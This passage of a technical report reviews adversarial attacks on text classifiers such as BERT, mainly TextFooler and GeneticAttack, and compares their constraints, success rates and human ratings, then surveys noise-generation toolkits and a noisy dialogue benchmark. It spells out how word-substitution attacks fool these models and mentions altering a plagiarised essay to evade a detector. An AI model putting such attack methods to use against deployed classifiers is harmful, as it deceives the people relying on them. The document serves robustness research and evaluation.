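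Their example is the phrase "Perfect performance by the actor", which a BERT classifier rated positive with 99% confidence. TextFooler, the attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced, changed "Perfect" to "Spotless", and the classifier rated the result negative with 100% confidence. TextFooler works in four steps:

1. It deletes each word in turn, measures how much the classifier's output changes, and ranks the words by that change. It leaves common words such as "the" alone.
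2. For the highest-ranked word, it looks up as many as 50 words with similar word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum.
3. It drops candidates that are a different part of speech. It also drops those that change the sentence too much according to a sentence encoder, a model that represents a whole sentence as one vector.
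4. It tries the remaining candidates on the classifier. If any of them changes the answer, it keeps the one that leaves the sentence most similar and stops. Otherwise it keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

This is a greedy search, because it takes the best option at each step and never goes back. GeneticAttack, introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), keeps 60 altered versions of the text at once. If none of them fools the classifier, it combines pairs of them, favouring the versions that came closest, and takes each word at random from one of the two. It then replaces one more word in each new version and repeats this for up to 20 rounds.

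Neither program can try every altered text. With $T$ substitutes for each of $W$ words, there are $(T+1)^W-1$ of them, or about 3.5 billion for a ten-word sentence with eight substitutes per word.

Each model also ends up with its own set of altered sentences. Jin and colleagues gave BERT the altered film reviews that had fooled an LSTM network, and BERT classified 88% of them correctly. Attack success rates for two models therefore come from different noisy test sets, even if the clean sentences and the attack are the same.

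### Why TextFooler looked stronger

Jin and colleagues compared the results of their attack, TextFooler, with those published for GeneticAttack. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, TextFooler succeeded 99.7% of the time and changed 5.1% of the words, against 97.0% and 14.7% for GeneticAttack. On SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the success rates were 95.8% for TextFooler and 70.0% for GeneticAttack.

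The metric at least was consistent. Alzantot and colleagues attacked only examples that the model got right, and Jin and colleagues' percentages match the relative drop in accuracy, which amounts to the same thing. Much else differed:

| | GeneticAttack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes considered per word | 8, which a language model cuts to 4 | up to 50 |
| Minimum similarity of swapped words | 0.75 | 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the source |
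| Share of words it may change | 20% on IMDB, 25% on SNLI | no limit |
| Sentence encoder | no | yes |
| Goal on SNLI | turn "follows" into "contradicts" or the reverse | any wrong answer |
| Length of IMDB reviews | at most 100 words | 215 words on average |

They also attacked different models. Alzantot and colleagues attacked an SNLI model that added up the word vectors of each sentence, while Jin and colleagues attacked InferSent.

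The similarity figures of 0.5 and 0.75 come from Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, although Jin and colleagues' own paper gives 0.7. GeneticAttack's 0.75 is a conversion, because Alzantot and colleagues had set a maximum distance of 0.5 between word vectors. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1,

$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = 2-2\cos\theta$$

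so a squared distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.75. TextAttack's version of the attack uses the squared distance. Alzantot and colleagues describe the plain distance, for which the same 0.5 would mean a stricter similarity of 0.875. A reader who saw "0.5" in descriptions of both attacks could easily take two very different limits for the same one.

### The two searches under the same constraints

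Morris and colleagues used TextAttack to run GeneticAttack's and TextFooler's searches with TextFooler's constraints. They attacked BERT on 1,000 sentences from MR, a set of short film reviews. GeneticAttack's search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's 91.1%. The genetic search also changed slightly fewer words (17.2% against 18.9%), but it needed 3,226 queries to the model per example, about 42 times TextFooler's 77.

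With 1,000 examples, the 3.9-point difference has a standard error of about 1.1, even if the two results are treated as independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Morris and colleagues concluded that TextFooler's published advantage came from more lenient constraints. For these sentences and this model, their experiment rules out a better search as the explanation, but it doesn't separate the effect of the similarity threshold from the effects of the different goals and models in the original papers.

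The same paper gives TextFooler's success rate on MR as 86.6%, without explaining the difference from 91.1%. The lower value is probably Jin and colleagues' original result, because their BERT model's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, a relative drop of 86.6%. The values that Morris and colleagues give for IMDB and Yelp, a set of business reviews, also match the accuracies in the earlier paper. The 91.1% comes from the new run in TextAttack, and the TextAttack paper gives a third value, 88.7%. The success rate of nominally the same attack on the same dataset thus differs between runs by as much as it did between the two searches.

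*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples* compared the searches on only one dataset. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, ran a broader comparison with three sources of substitutes: word vectors, HowNet (a database that breaks words down into basic units of meaning) and WordNet (a database of synonyms). Each source came with its own fixed constraints. These are some of the success rates against BERT, in per cent:

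| Search | Yelp, word vectors | Yelp, HowNet | Yelp, WordNet | MR, word vectors | MR, HowNet | MR, WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy with ranked words, as in TextFooler | 33.7 | 91.9 | 54.3 | 17.0 | 53.6 | 54.0 |
| Greedy, trying every word at each step | 39.5 | 93.2 | 63.2 | 20.6 | 78.6 | 59.4 |
| Genetic | 37.6 | 89.3 | 62.1 | 21.8 | 80.0 | 65.6 |

The genetic search beat TextFooler's in five of the six columns and lost on Yelp with HowNet. The simpler plain greedy search beat the genetic search in all three Yelp columns. So the reversal mostly holds, but it isn't evidence that genetic search is the best method. The substitutes and constraints mattered more than the search. Changing only these took TextFooler's search from 33.7% to 91.9% on Yelp, while no two searches in the table differ by more than 9 points within a Yelp column.

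A comparison can also mislead when it holds the wrong thing fixed. To test whether ranking the words mattered, Jin and colleagues replaced words in random order but kept the share of changed words the same. BERT's accuracy on MR fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when the words were ranked. Yoo and colleagues also used a random order but let the search continue until it succeeded or ran out of words. On MR, random order did about as well as TextFooler's ranking with two of the three sources of substitutes and 5 points worse with the third, HowNet. Ranking seems to help mainly by reducing the number of replacements a successful attack needs.

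TextAttack lets researchers test attacks under the same constraints, but its ready-made versions of published attacks each come with their own. The TextAttack paper reports success rates on MR of 88.7% for TextFooler and 40.7% for a faster version of GeneticAttack. Morris and colleagues explain that the faster version has stricter language checks. A researcher who ran both with default settings would conclude that TextFooler was more than twice as effective. Comparing the searches requires giving both attacks the same constraints.

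### How readers rated the altered sentences

A high attack success rate indicates a weak model only if the altered sentences still mean the same thing. Morris and colleagues collected ten ratings for each of 100 successful examples per combination of attack and dataset. Raters saw the original and altered text side by side and rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues proposed.

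TextFooler got the better rating despite its looser limit on word similarity. Morris and colleagues suggest this may be because it also used a sentence encoder, so "more lenient" describes its word threshold better than its output as a whole. The ratings also don't compare the attacks under equal conditions, since TextFooler's examples had fooled BERT and GeneticAttack's had fooled an LSTM.

Some of the changes were plainly wrong. TextFooler turned "hardly memorable" into "just memorable" and "beautifully articulated portrayals" into "terribly jointed portrayals". Both counted as successful attacks because BERT's prediction changed, but the new predictions arguably fit the new sentences, so such examples violate label preservation. In 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's, a grammar checker found more errors than in the original.

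The earlier papers had reported much better ratings. Jin and colleagues' judges gave TextFooler's MR examples a similarity of 0.91 out of 1. Volunteers rated Alzantot and colleagues' examples 2.23 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). Morris and colleagues asked about meaning directly because, they argue, people call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the meaning has changed. Differences in how the question is worded can make human ratings as hard to compare as the attacks.

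They then used ratings to set new thresholds. Judgements of word pairs led them to a minimum word similarity of 0.9. With that in place, they generated examples at five levels of sentence similarity between 0.95 and 0.99, had people rate them, and chose 0.98. They replaced TextFooler's sentence encoder with a version of BERT trained to judge similarity and added the grammar checker. They called the result TFAdjusted. It uses TextFooler's search, but its success rates are far lower:

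| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | not rated | not rated |
| Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | not rated | not rated |
| Success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Success rate, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Difference in points | 71.1 | 87.9 | 76.0 | 87.3 | 80.3 |

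MNLI is another test of whether one sentence follows from another. The success rate fell by at least 71 points on every dataset, and the meaning rating rose to about 4, or just below 4 on Yelp. TFAdjusted's altered sentences were also harder to spot. People asked to tell real MR sentences from altered ones were right 69.2% of the time with TextFooler and 58.8% with TFAdjusted, compared with 50% for guessing.

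To find out which constraint had the largest effect, Morris and colleagues removed one at a time and measured the success rate again:

| Constraint removed | Yelp | IMDB | MR | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 13.9% | 10.6% | 14.3% | 7.2% |
| Word similarity | 74.6% | 87.1% | 52.9% | 82.7% | 69.8% |
| Sentence similarity | 22.9% | 45.0% | 28.7% | 44.4% | 31.2% |
| Grammar check | 5.8% | 15.0% | 11.6% | 15.4% | 9.0% |

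The minimum word similarity affects the attack success rate far more than the other constraints do, so a paper that reports the rate without it omits the setting most likely to explain the result. The grammar check had little effect on its own, perhaps because the other two constraints had already removed most of the ungrammatical sentences.

Under these strict constraints, the genetic search again did better on MR, with 12.0% against 10.6%, but it used 4,432 queries per example against 27. This lead is much less certain than the one under loose constraints, because it amounts to about 14 examples in 1,000 and its unpaired standard error is also 1.4 points. A paired comparison of the individual examples might show whether the lead is real, but the paper reports only the totals.

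### Training on attack examples

Researchers also disagree about whether training on successful attacks makes a model more robust. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 altered reviews to the IMDB training set and found no benefit on the test set, although the model classified nearly all the altered training reviews correctly. But when Jin and colleagues retrained BERT with TextFooler's examples, its accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI.

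Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on MR with 7,382 examples from TextFooler and, separately, 825 from TFAdjusted. They trained five models on each dataset from different random starting points and found no significant change in robustness. Because results varied considerably between training runs, they suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained one model per dataset and got a favourable run. Their explanation is plausible. A gain of 7 points on 1,000 examples is too large to come from the choice of test sentences, but it could come from differences between training runs, which the test set's sampling error doesn't measure.

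The training method may matter too. The TextAttack paper describes training in which the attack regularly generates new examples that target the model's current weaknesses. Training an LSTM this way on 3,000 sentences raised its accuracy under TextFooler's attack from 2.2% to 29.6%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 77.3% to 61.9%. The other three experiments each added a fixed batch of examples, but they also used different models and data, so the larger gain can't be attributed to the regular updates alone.

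### Whether strict constraints exclude realistic attacks

Morris and colleagues took the low success rates of TFAdjusted as a sign that models are fairly robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. That only follows if the strict constraints remove mostly bad examples. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) argue that the constraints also remove many good ones, and they blame the sentence encoders. For example, the encoder in TextFooler gives "This movie is so good" a similarity of 0.90 with "This movie is so bad" and 0.89 with "This movie is so tasty", so no similarity threshold could accept the second change and reject the first.

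They built a different encoder from classifiers trained on labelled data and had five people judge whether successful attacks kept the meaning. On Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, the results were as follows:

| Attack and encoder | Success rate | Success rate after human check |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, original encoder | 96.4% | 41.5% |
| TextFooler, new encoder | 89.0% | 61.4% |
| TFAdjusted, new encoder | 12.6% | 11.8% |

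Almost all of TFAdjusted's attacks were valid, but it found less than a fifth of the valid attacks that TextFooler found with the same encoder. This is good evidence that a low success rate under strict constraints understates how often a valid attack exists. However, Herel and colleagues also set a lower standard for "valid" than Morris and colleagues did. They told raters to ignore grammar and accepted an average of 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4, whereas Morris and colleagues wanted people to agree, on average, that the meaning was the same.

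Herel and colleagues also call TFAdjusted "barely usable" because it succeeded less than 3% of the time with TextFooler's original encoder. But Morris and colleagues, who built TFAdjusted, chose its 0.98 threshold for a different encoder and measured a 10.6% success rate on MR with that encoder. The lower figure therefore doesn't describe TFAdjusted as they built it.

Morris and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection, writing that their constraints are not the best choice for every situation and that some uses need fewer or looser ones. For example, someone who alters a plagiarised essay to get past a detector needs correct grammar, but someone who shares an illegal copy of a document doesn't need to hide the changes, because the readers know about them and only care about the content. A single strict set of constraints can therefore make two searches comparable, but measuring the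 risk to a particular system requires constraints that match what its attacker would need.

An attack on a sentiment classifier may not need to preserve a sentence's exact meaning, because the correct label often stays the same when the meaning changes. When Jin and colleagues asked people to label altered MR sentences, 92% received the same label as the originals.

### Attacks written by people

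If the programs fail only because they choose substitutes badly, people should do better. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) tested this with 43 participants and 170 IMDB reviews. Participants could replace single words but not add or delete any, and after each change they saw the output of a RoBERTa classifier, a model similar to BERT. They fooled it in 86% of cases when they could ignore meaning and grammar, but in only 49% when they had to preserve both.

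Other people then rated the sentiment of the altered reviews. Only 58% of the participants' successful attacks kept the original sentiment, compared with 93% for TextFooler and 86% for GeneticAttack. Among the attacks that kept it, naturalness ratings did not differ significantly between human and automated attacks. People needed far fewer queries, though, averaging 11 per successful attack, compared with 515 for TextFooler and 3,558 for GeneticAttack.

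One of TextFooler's word substitutions shows how its figure for sentiment can be so high even though its ratings for meaning were mediocre. It replaced "dullest" with "neatest" in a complaint about one of the dullest films the reviewer had ever seen. The new word means nearly the opposite, but raters still gave the review the most negative score possible, presumably because the rest of the text was clearly negative.

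The programs ran with TextAttack's default settings, with GeneticAttack in its faster, stricter version. GeneticAttack succeeded in 38.2% of cases and TextFooler in 99.4%. A year after the comparison under equal constraints, a reader might again conclude from these results that TextFooler's search is far better.

The researchers concluded that it may be unrealistic to expect even people to replace single words without changing the meaning, and suggested changing whole phrases instead. Part of the difficulty is that the candidate words can be poor substitutes. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) lists "Dated", "Pour" and "Orn" among the replacements that word vectors produce for "On".

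*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) still uses genetic search to make the classifier answer wrongly while keeping the text as similar to the original as possible. Attacks that use a language model to rewrite whole sentences would make equal rules harder to set. They don't swap one word for another, so a minimum word similarity, the most effective constraint in TFAdjusted, wouldn't apply. Researchers would have to rely on sentence encoders, which have difficulty telling "good" from "bad", or on people who check the examples, as in the fixed test set AdvGLUE.

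## Shared perturbation toolkits: what they standardise and what they leave open

The two TED studies disagreed partly because each team wrote its own perturbation generator, and the comparison between TextFooler and GeneticAttack became fair only when both ran in one software package. Researchers can address this problem by sharing the program that makes the noise, and several groups have published toolkits for this purpose. If two papers use the same toolkit, "keyboard typo" can mean the same rule in both. But the rule doesn't determine which words are changed or how many, and it doesn't guarantee that the original answer is still correct for the altered text.

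### NL-Augmenter

*NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues) describes the largest of these collections, with 117 transformations (perturbation generators, in this report's terms) and 23 filters. A filter checks whether each example meets a condition, such as being toxic or longer than a given length, and so selects part of a dataset without changing it. The transformations range from typing errors to deliberate distortions. One turns "John likes expensive Italian pizzas" into "Jo4n lik3s 3xpensiv3 1talian pizzas", and another puts the sentence in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*.

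The organisers ran a workshop to which people submitted Python code instead of papers. They advertised on mailing lists, wrote to researchers who had published on paraphrasing or robustness, and made every contributor a co-author, so the paper has more than 120 co-authors. They accepted 140 of 170 submissions. At least two reviewers examined each submission in public, and the organisers made the final decision. They rejected duplicates and transformations that changed the correct label without keeping track of the change. They almost always accepted rules based on established resources such as WordNet. Transformations that used a trained model had a better chance if their contributors reported how well the model worked.

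Each entry carries tags in three groups. The first covers the entry's purpose, task, language and linguistic level. The second covers its effect on the text, for example whether the meaning is "always preserved" or "possibly changed". The third covers how it works, such as whether it uses rules or a model. A script collected some tags from the code, but people had to assign most of the effect tags by hand.

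The contributors then tested the transformations on four fine-tuned models, altering a random 20% of each validation set. The table shows the average change in score, with the number of transformations averaged in parentheses. SST-2 consists of short film reviews, and in QQP the model judges whether two questions are duplicates.

| Level of the change | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
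| Whole words | −5.8 (30) | −5.0 (30) | −4.4 (30) | −2.4 (25) |
| Word endings and other inflection | −25.5 (2) | −21.5 (2) | −28.5 (2) | −4.5 (2) |
| Characters | −16.5 (2) | −12.5 (2) | −31.0 (1) | −26.0 (2) |

Dhole and colleagues conclude that changes to characters and inflection hurt performance much more than changes to words. The direction of this difference is plausible, but the averages that show such a large gap are each based on one or two transformations, and the 31-point loss on MNLI comes from a single one.

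The metric is also unclear. The paper describes it as a percentage of the original performance, but it seems to be the absolute drop. Replacing letters with similar-looking ones lowered accuracy from 94% to 56% on SST-2, from 92% to 69% on QQP and from 91% to 47% on MNLI, and the results list these changes as −38, −23 and −44. Another entry records a 94-point loss on SST-2 for a transformation that altered 0% of the sentences. Unchanged text can't lower a model's accuracy, so one run probably failed. If the average drop of 9.3 points over 52 text-classification transformations includes that value, it accounts for 1.8 of those points.

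Transformations that contributors had tagged as always preserving meaning lowered scores more on all four datasets than those tagged as possibly changing it (9.8 points against 5.5 on SST-2). Dhole and colleagues suspect inconsistent tagging. They call their analysis shallow and recommend studying each transformation separately, which seems right, since the averages combine transformations that altered every sentence with others that altered almost none. A transformation that leaves most sentences unchanged will look harmless however much it lowers scores on the rest.

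### CheckList, Robustness Gym and TextFlint

The other toolkits have fewer transformations but standardise things that NL-Augmenter leaves open.

Each test in CheckList, published in 2020, targets a linguistic ability, such as handling negation or working out whom a pronoun refers to. Users choose the ability and write templates that generate examples of it. A failure therefore points to a particular weakness, which a lower average score on misspelled text doesn't do. Moradi and Samwald object that many of the tests require users to invent examples from scratch, which takes time, and that these examples may cover only a small part of the language the model will have to process.

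*Robustness Gym* standardises how researchers store and report tests. Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021) designed it to provide one interface for four kinds of test that usually needed separate tools: selected parts of a dataset, transformations, adversarial attacks and ready-made test sets. Users save a collection of tests as a "testbench" with a version number, which others can run on their own models. Goel and colleagues also found that, of 3,301 models on the sharing site Hugging Face in September 2020, only 197 (6%) came with any evaluation results.

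Of the three toolkits, only TextFlint was released with altered texts on a large scale. *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applies 20 general and 60 task-specific transformations to 24 existing datasets and offers the resulting 6,903 test sets for download. Users can also make their own test sets by writing a settings file that names the transformations and their parameters, such as a probability of 0.3 for simulated text-scanning errors. The program saves each altered example with its original, which automatically provides a control set. In a test of opinions about restaurants, for example, Gui and colleagues could alter 847 reviews in one way but only 582 in another, and they report the clean score separately for each group.

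TextFlint reports that BERT lost more than half of its accuracy on some tasks and concludes that most of the models are almost unusable in practice. One of the tests behind this claim changes "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries" to "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries" and asks about the burgers. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 37.2%, but the correct answer also changed, so the test measures sensitivity to a relevant change rather than robustness as defined in this report. In a second test, the fries become soggy and the correct answer about the burgers stays the same. BERT's accuracy still fell from 90.6% to 52.5%, which is a robustness failure. Misspelled names had a much smaller effect on named entity recognition, the task of finding names in text, where BERT's F1 score fell from 92.2 to 85.0. A single "TextFlint score" would combine results for these different abilities and tasks.

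### KaziText: noise rates from corrected texts

Sharing a generator makes noise consistent without making it realistic. Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, objected that researchers had so far set the amount and type of noise "arbitrarily". Their program, KaziText, estimates both from texts that people wrote and others corrected. It works as follows:

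1. It reads collections that list, for each sentence, which words an annotator corrected and how.
2. It counts eight types of error: missing accents, wrong capitals, spelling, prefixes and suffixes, punctuation, spacing, word order, and common phrases that writers confuse, such as "the" and "a". The frequencies become probabilities.
3. It measures how much the error rate varies between sentences, because real errors cluster in some sentences and spare others.
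4. It saves these numbers as a profile of one group of writers, such as Czech schoolchildren or learners of German. Each profile has one version for making training data and another for making test data.
5. To alter a clean sentence, it first draws an error rate for that sentence and then adds errors according to the profile. Users can scale the overall rate up or down.

For tasks with a label on every word, it uses only the first four types, because the others could add or remove words, so that the labels no longer match the words.

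One fixed noise rate would misrepresent some writers, because the share of words with errors varied across the collections from 4.7% for native English students to 22.1% in essays by learners of Czech. It was 11.5% and 11.7% in two collections by learners of English, and 15.6% in Czech web discussions.

Náplava and colleagues tested models on up to 30% altered words, repeated every experiment with five random seeds and reported the average and spread. Performance fell roughly in a straight line as the noise rate rose. At the same rate, profiles with different mixtures of errors had similar effects, so they conclude that the amount of noise matters far more than the distribution of types. That seems to hold for the mixtures they tested, but some single types of error are much worse than others for particular tasks:

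| Task | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding dictionary forms of words | Czech learners' errors | 20 times as many mistakes as on clean text |
| Labelling parts of speech | Czech learners' errors | 8 times as many mistakes |
| Finding names, English | all lower case | F1 falls from 91.7 to 49.0 |
| Finding names, Czech | all lower case | F1 falls from 83.1 to 50.7 |
| Finding names, German | all lower case | F1 falls from 82.7 to 73.6 |
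| Czech-English translation | no accents at all | about 10 BLEU lower |

Lower-casing affects languages differently because German capitalises every noun. A capital letter in German is therefore weak evidence that a word is a name, and a model trained on German presumably relies on it less. Testing only in German would make lower-casing seem fairly mild.

They also tested whether training on KaziText's noise helps with real errors, using 2,223 Czech sentences that users had typed into the translation site Reverso, along with hand-corrected versions.

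| System | BLEU, as typed | BLEU, corrected by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean text | 43.3 | 50.9 |
| Trained on clean and noisy text | 47.0 | 50.5 |
| Trained on clean text, with an automatic corrector first | 44.1 | 50.4 |

Errors lowered the ordinary system's score by 7.6 points. Noise training recovered 3.7 of them while lowering the score on corrected text by 0.4. This is a better result than Karpukhin and colleagues got on Reddit comments, where their training noise made little difference. But Náplava and colleagues didn't train a translation model on noise with arbitrary settings, so the gain can't be credited to estimating the settings. The Reverso sentences may also contain more of the accidental errors that any such training addresses. For tasks with less training data, such as finding names, the automatic corrector worked better than noise training.

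How well a profile suits a test depends on the text it was built from. Most of KaziText's material comes from language learners and students, so someone testing a banking assistant would need messages from people who write to banks, paired with corrections.

### Which alterations keep the meaning

A test set with a realistic noise rate is still unreliable if the alterations make its labels wrong. Moradi and Samwald asked 20 people to compare original and altered texts. Each person judged 30 examples of the alterations that Moradi and Samwald considered safe: all the character-level ones, repeated words, wrong verb tenses, and confusion of singular and plural verbs. On average, 94% were understandable and kept the meaning. Each person also judged 20 examples with deleted words, synonyms, added or removed negation, or changed word order. Of these, 39% still made sense and fitted the original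 label, 12% made sense but needed a new label, and 49% no longer made sense.

In their own tests, Moradi and Samwald checked the deletion, synonym and negation examples by hand, correcting or discarding them until they had 200 per dataset. Each example took about a minute to check. They did not check the examples with changed word order, even though they had put these in the riskier group in the user study. Some of the fall in BERT's question-classification score under changed word order, from 90.4 to 74.5, may therefore come from questions that nobody could have answered.

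RobTest tries to avoid most of this manual work. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, start from the idea that a lightly altered text is more likely to keep its meaning than a heavily altered one. They measure the degree of alteration in three ways:

$$D_{\text{char}}=\frac{\text{characters changed}}{\text{all characters}} \qquad D_{\text{word}}=\frac{\text{words changed}}{\text{all words}} \qquad D_{\text{sentence}}=1-\cos(x,x')$$

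The last one compares the sentence vectors of the original and the altered text. RobTest calculates a score at each degree and combines the scores so that light alterations count most. With $\theta_1$ for the heaviest alteration and $\theta_n$ for the lightest,

$$V_1=\theta_1 \qquad V_t=\beta V_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\theta_t$$

and $V_n$ is the final score. Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5. With five degrees, the lightest then makes up half of the score, the next a quarter, and the heaviest about 6%. They write that a smaller $\beta$ gives more weight to heavily altered text, but in their formula it gives less. Anyone who followed the description instead of the formula would get the opposite of what they wanted.

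To check the idea, three annotators judged 50 successful attacks for each type and degree. These are some of the shares they considered valid, meaning that the label and the relevant meaning had survived:

| Type of alteration | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, one per altered word | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 64% |
| Typos, share of all characters | 96% | 94% | 26% | 6% | 2% |
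| Wrong inflection ("watched" for "watch") | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Synonyms | 44% | 32% | 20% | 14% | 14% |
| New sentence structure | not rated | 28% | 6% | 2% | 0% |

Validity falls as more of the text is altered, and Chen and colleagues found that the degree of alteration predicted validity better than grammar checks, sentence similarity or a language model's estimate of naturalness. But the type of alteration matters at least as much. Even with 5% of words replaced, fewer than half of the successful synonym attacks were valid, while 64% of the one-per-word typo attacks were still valid with 80% of words altered. Giving light alterations more weight therefore works for typos but can't make the synonym score trustworthy. Chen and colleagues suggest using the human ratings as weights, which would address this problem more directly.

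The two rows for typos also show why a perturbation degree needs a definition. Every successful attack is valid if "0.3" means one wrong letter in 30% of words, but only about a quarter are if it means errors in 30% of all characters.

RobTest also reports two kinds of accuracy. The first is the average share of altered versions that the model gets right. The second counts an example as correct only if the model gets all of its altered versions right. RobTest makes at least 100 versions of each example at each degree. Adding versions can lower the second measure but never raise it, so results from two papers are comparable only if both used the same number.

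### How one toolkit produces different test sets

Suppose two research groups use the same generator, which swaps two neighbouring letters inside words of at least four letters. Both start from the request "please move my dentist appointment to Friday morning" and ask a model to identify the day.

| What differs | Altered request |
|---|---|
| First group: seed 1, one word altered | please mvoe my dentist appointment to Friday morning |
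| Seed 2 | please move my dentist appointment to Firday morning |
| Half of the eligible words altered | plaese move my dnetist appointment to Friday mornnig |
| A newer version that also swaps the first letter | please omve my dentist appointment to Friday morning |
| A filter that discards requests of more than seven words | none, because the request is no longer in the test |
| A source dataset in lower case | please mvoe my dentist appointment to friday morning |

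The second seed, unlike the first, damages the word that carries the answer. In the third row, the group asked for 50% but got 37.5%, because only six of the eight words are long enough to alter.

The effect of the seed largely averages out over a big test set, because each seed corrupts the important word in some requests and misses it in others. But a different noise rate, version or filter shifts the whole test in one direction, and adding more examples won't help. Filters can also be biased against the noise researchers want to study. Chen and colleagues point out that a threshold on similarity or naturalness may remove a sentence containing "chancs" and "takke", although real users make such errors.

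Publishing the seed isn't always enough to recreate a test set. NL-Augmenter's code template sets the seed to 0 by default, but many programs draw all their random choices from a single sequence, so if one group removes a duplicate sentence near the start of the data, every later sentence can receive different errors. NL-Augmenter's robustness tests also chose at random which 20% of examples to alter. A transformation that paraphrases by translating a sentence into another language and back depends on the translation model, which may change or become unavailable.

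### What a paper has to publish

The safest solution is to publish the altered texts themselves. A paper whose score others can reproduce and compare should include:

- every altered example with its original, its correct answer and an identifier
- the model's answer to each altered example and each original, which makes paired comparison possible
- the exact version of the source dataset and of the toolkit
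- the full settings, including seeds, filters and the number of versions per example
- the noise rate achieved, and how many examples the filters removed
- the result of a human check on a sample, at least for alterations to whole words or sentences.

Another group can use the first two items to test a new model on the same examples without running the generator. The remaining items explain what the test measures and let others make a similar one.

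Sharing the generator as well is still useful because it can produce fresh examples for a new dataset. A fixed test set covers only the languages and tasks its creators chose, and developers may train on it by accident once it is public. But developers can also use a generator to make training data, and Náplava and colleagues observe that most researchers who train on noise use the same procedure for training and testing. As with Belinkov and Bisk's models, a high score on a toolkit's typos may then mean only that the model has trained on similar ones. KaziText's separate profiles for training and testing reduce the overlap, but both come from the same program and the same groups of writers. Testing on errors that people wrote avoids this problem, as long as those errors weren't also in the training data.

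## A dialogue benchmark with noise written by people

In November 2021, Sengupta and colleagues at Amazon released a shared noisy test set for dialogue systems so that robustness techniques could be compared. It covers seven types of noise, and annotators wrote the altered requests for four of them. But the type that contributes most to the benchmark's best-known result is text in all capitals, which a simple program generates.

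The benchmark exists in two versions. Krone, Sengupta and Mansour presented the first at a workshop in spring 2021, in *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise*. It had six types of noise, and anyone who wanted the data had to email the researchers. The November version added punctuation as a seventh type and made the data public.

### Intents, slots and the two source datasets

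A dialogue system that carries out tasks has to identify what a user wants and the relevant details. Intent classification assigns the whole request to one of a fixed list of purposes, such as finding a flight or asking about a fare. Slot labeling marks the words that give the details. In "book a flight from San Jose to NYC", "San Jose" fills the departure city slot and "NYC" fills the destination slot. The remaining words are called the carrier phrase.

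Sengupta and colleagues added noise to the test requests of two standard datasets:

| | ATIS | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | air travel | voice-assistant commands |
| Test requests | 893 | 700 |
| Intents | 20 | 7 |
| Kinds of slot | 69 | 39 |
| Average length | 11.3 words | 9.1 words |
| Different words in carrier phrases | 430 | 842 |

ATIS requests are longer but use only about half as many different words around the slots. A model trained on ATIS can therefore do well by learning that a few words, such as "flight" or "fare", nearly always go with one intent. That shortcut fails when a user picks another word.

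All the experiments used BERT with two outputs, one that chooses an intent for the whole request and one that labels each word. Intent classification is scored by accuracy and slot labeling by F1 over complete slot values.

### How they made the noisy test sets

| Noise type | Source | Example | ATIS requests | SNIPS requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviations | elicited from annotators | "tix" for "tickets" | 99 | 98 |
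| Morphological variants | elicited from annotators | "start booking a flight" | 115 | 101 |
| Synonyms | elicited from annotators | "reserve a flight" | 225 | 201 |
| Paraphrases | elicited from annotators | "can you book me a flight" | 217 | 197 |
| Misspellings | harvested errors in 15% of words | "buk a flight" | 893 | 700 |
| All capitals | rule | "BOOK A FLIGHT" | 893 | 700 |

A morphological variant changes the form of a word, for example from "book" to "booking". The seventh type, punctuation, exists only for ATIS because some SNIPS training requests already contain punctuation marks.

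To save money, Sengupta and colleagues gave the annotators only about 200 requests per dataset. They changed only the carrier phrase and skipped requests they couldn't alter sensibly. The ATIS abbreviation set, for example, covers only 13 of the 20 intents, so a fair comparison uses the control set for each noise type.

Internal data specialists then checked a quarter of each noisy set and made sure that at least 95% of that sample was realistic and typical of its noise type. For the 99 ATIS abbreviations, that allows at most one unrealistic example in a sample of about 25 requests. The published criteria don't include whether the original intent was still correct, which matters for some of the synonyms.

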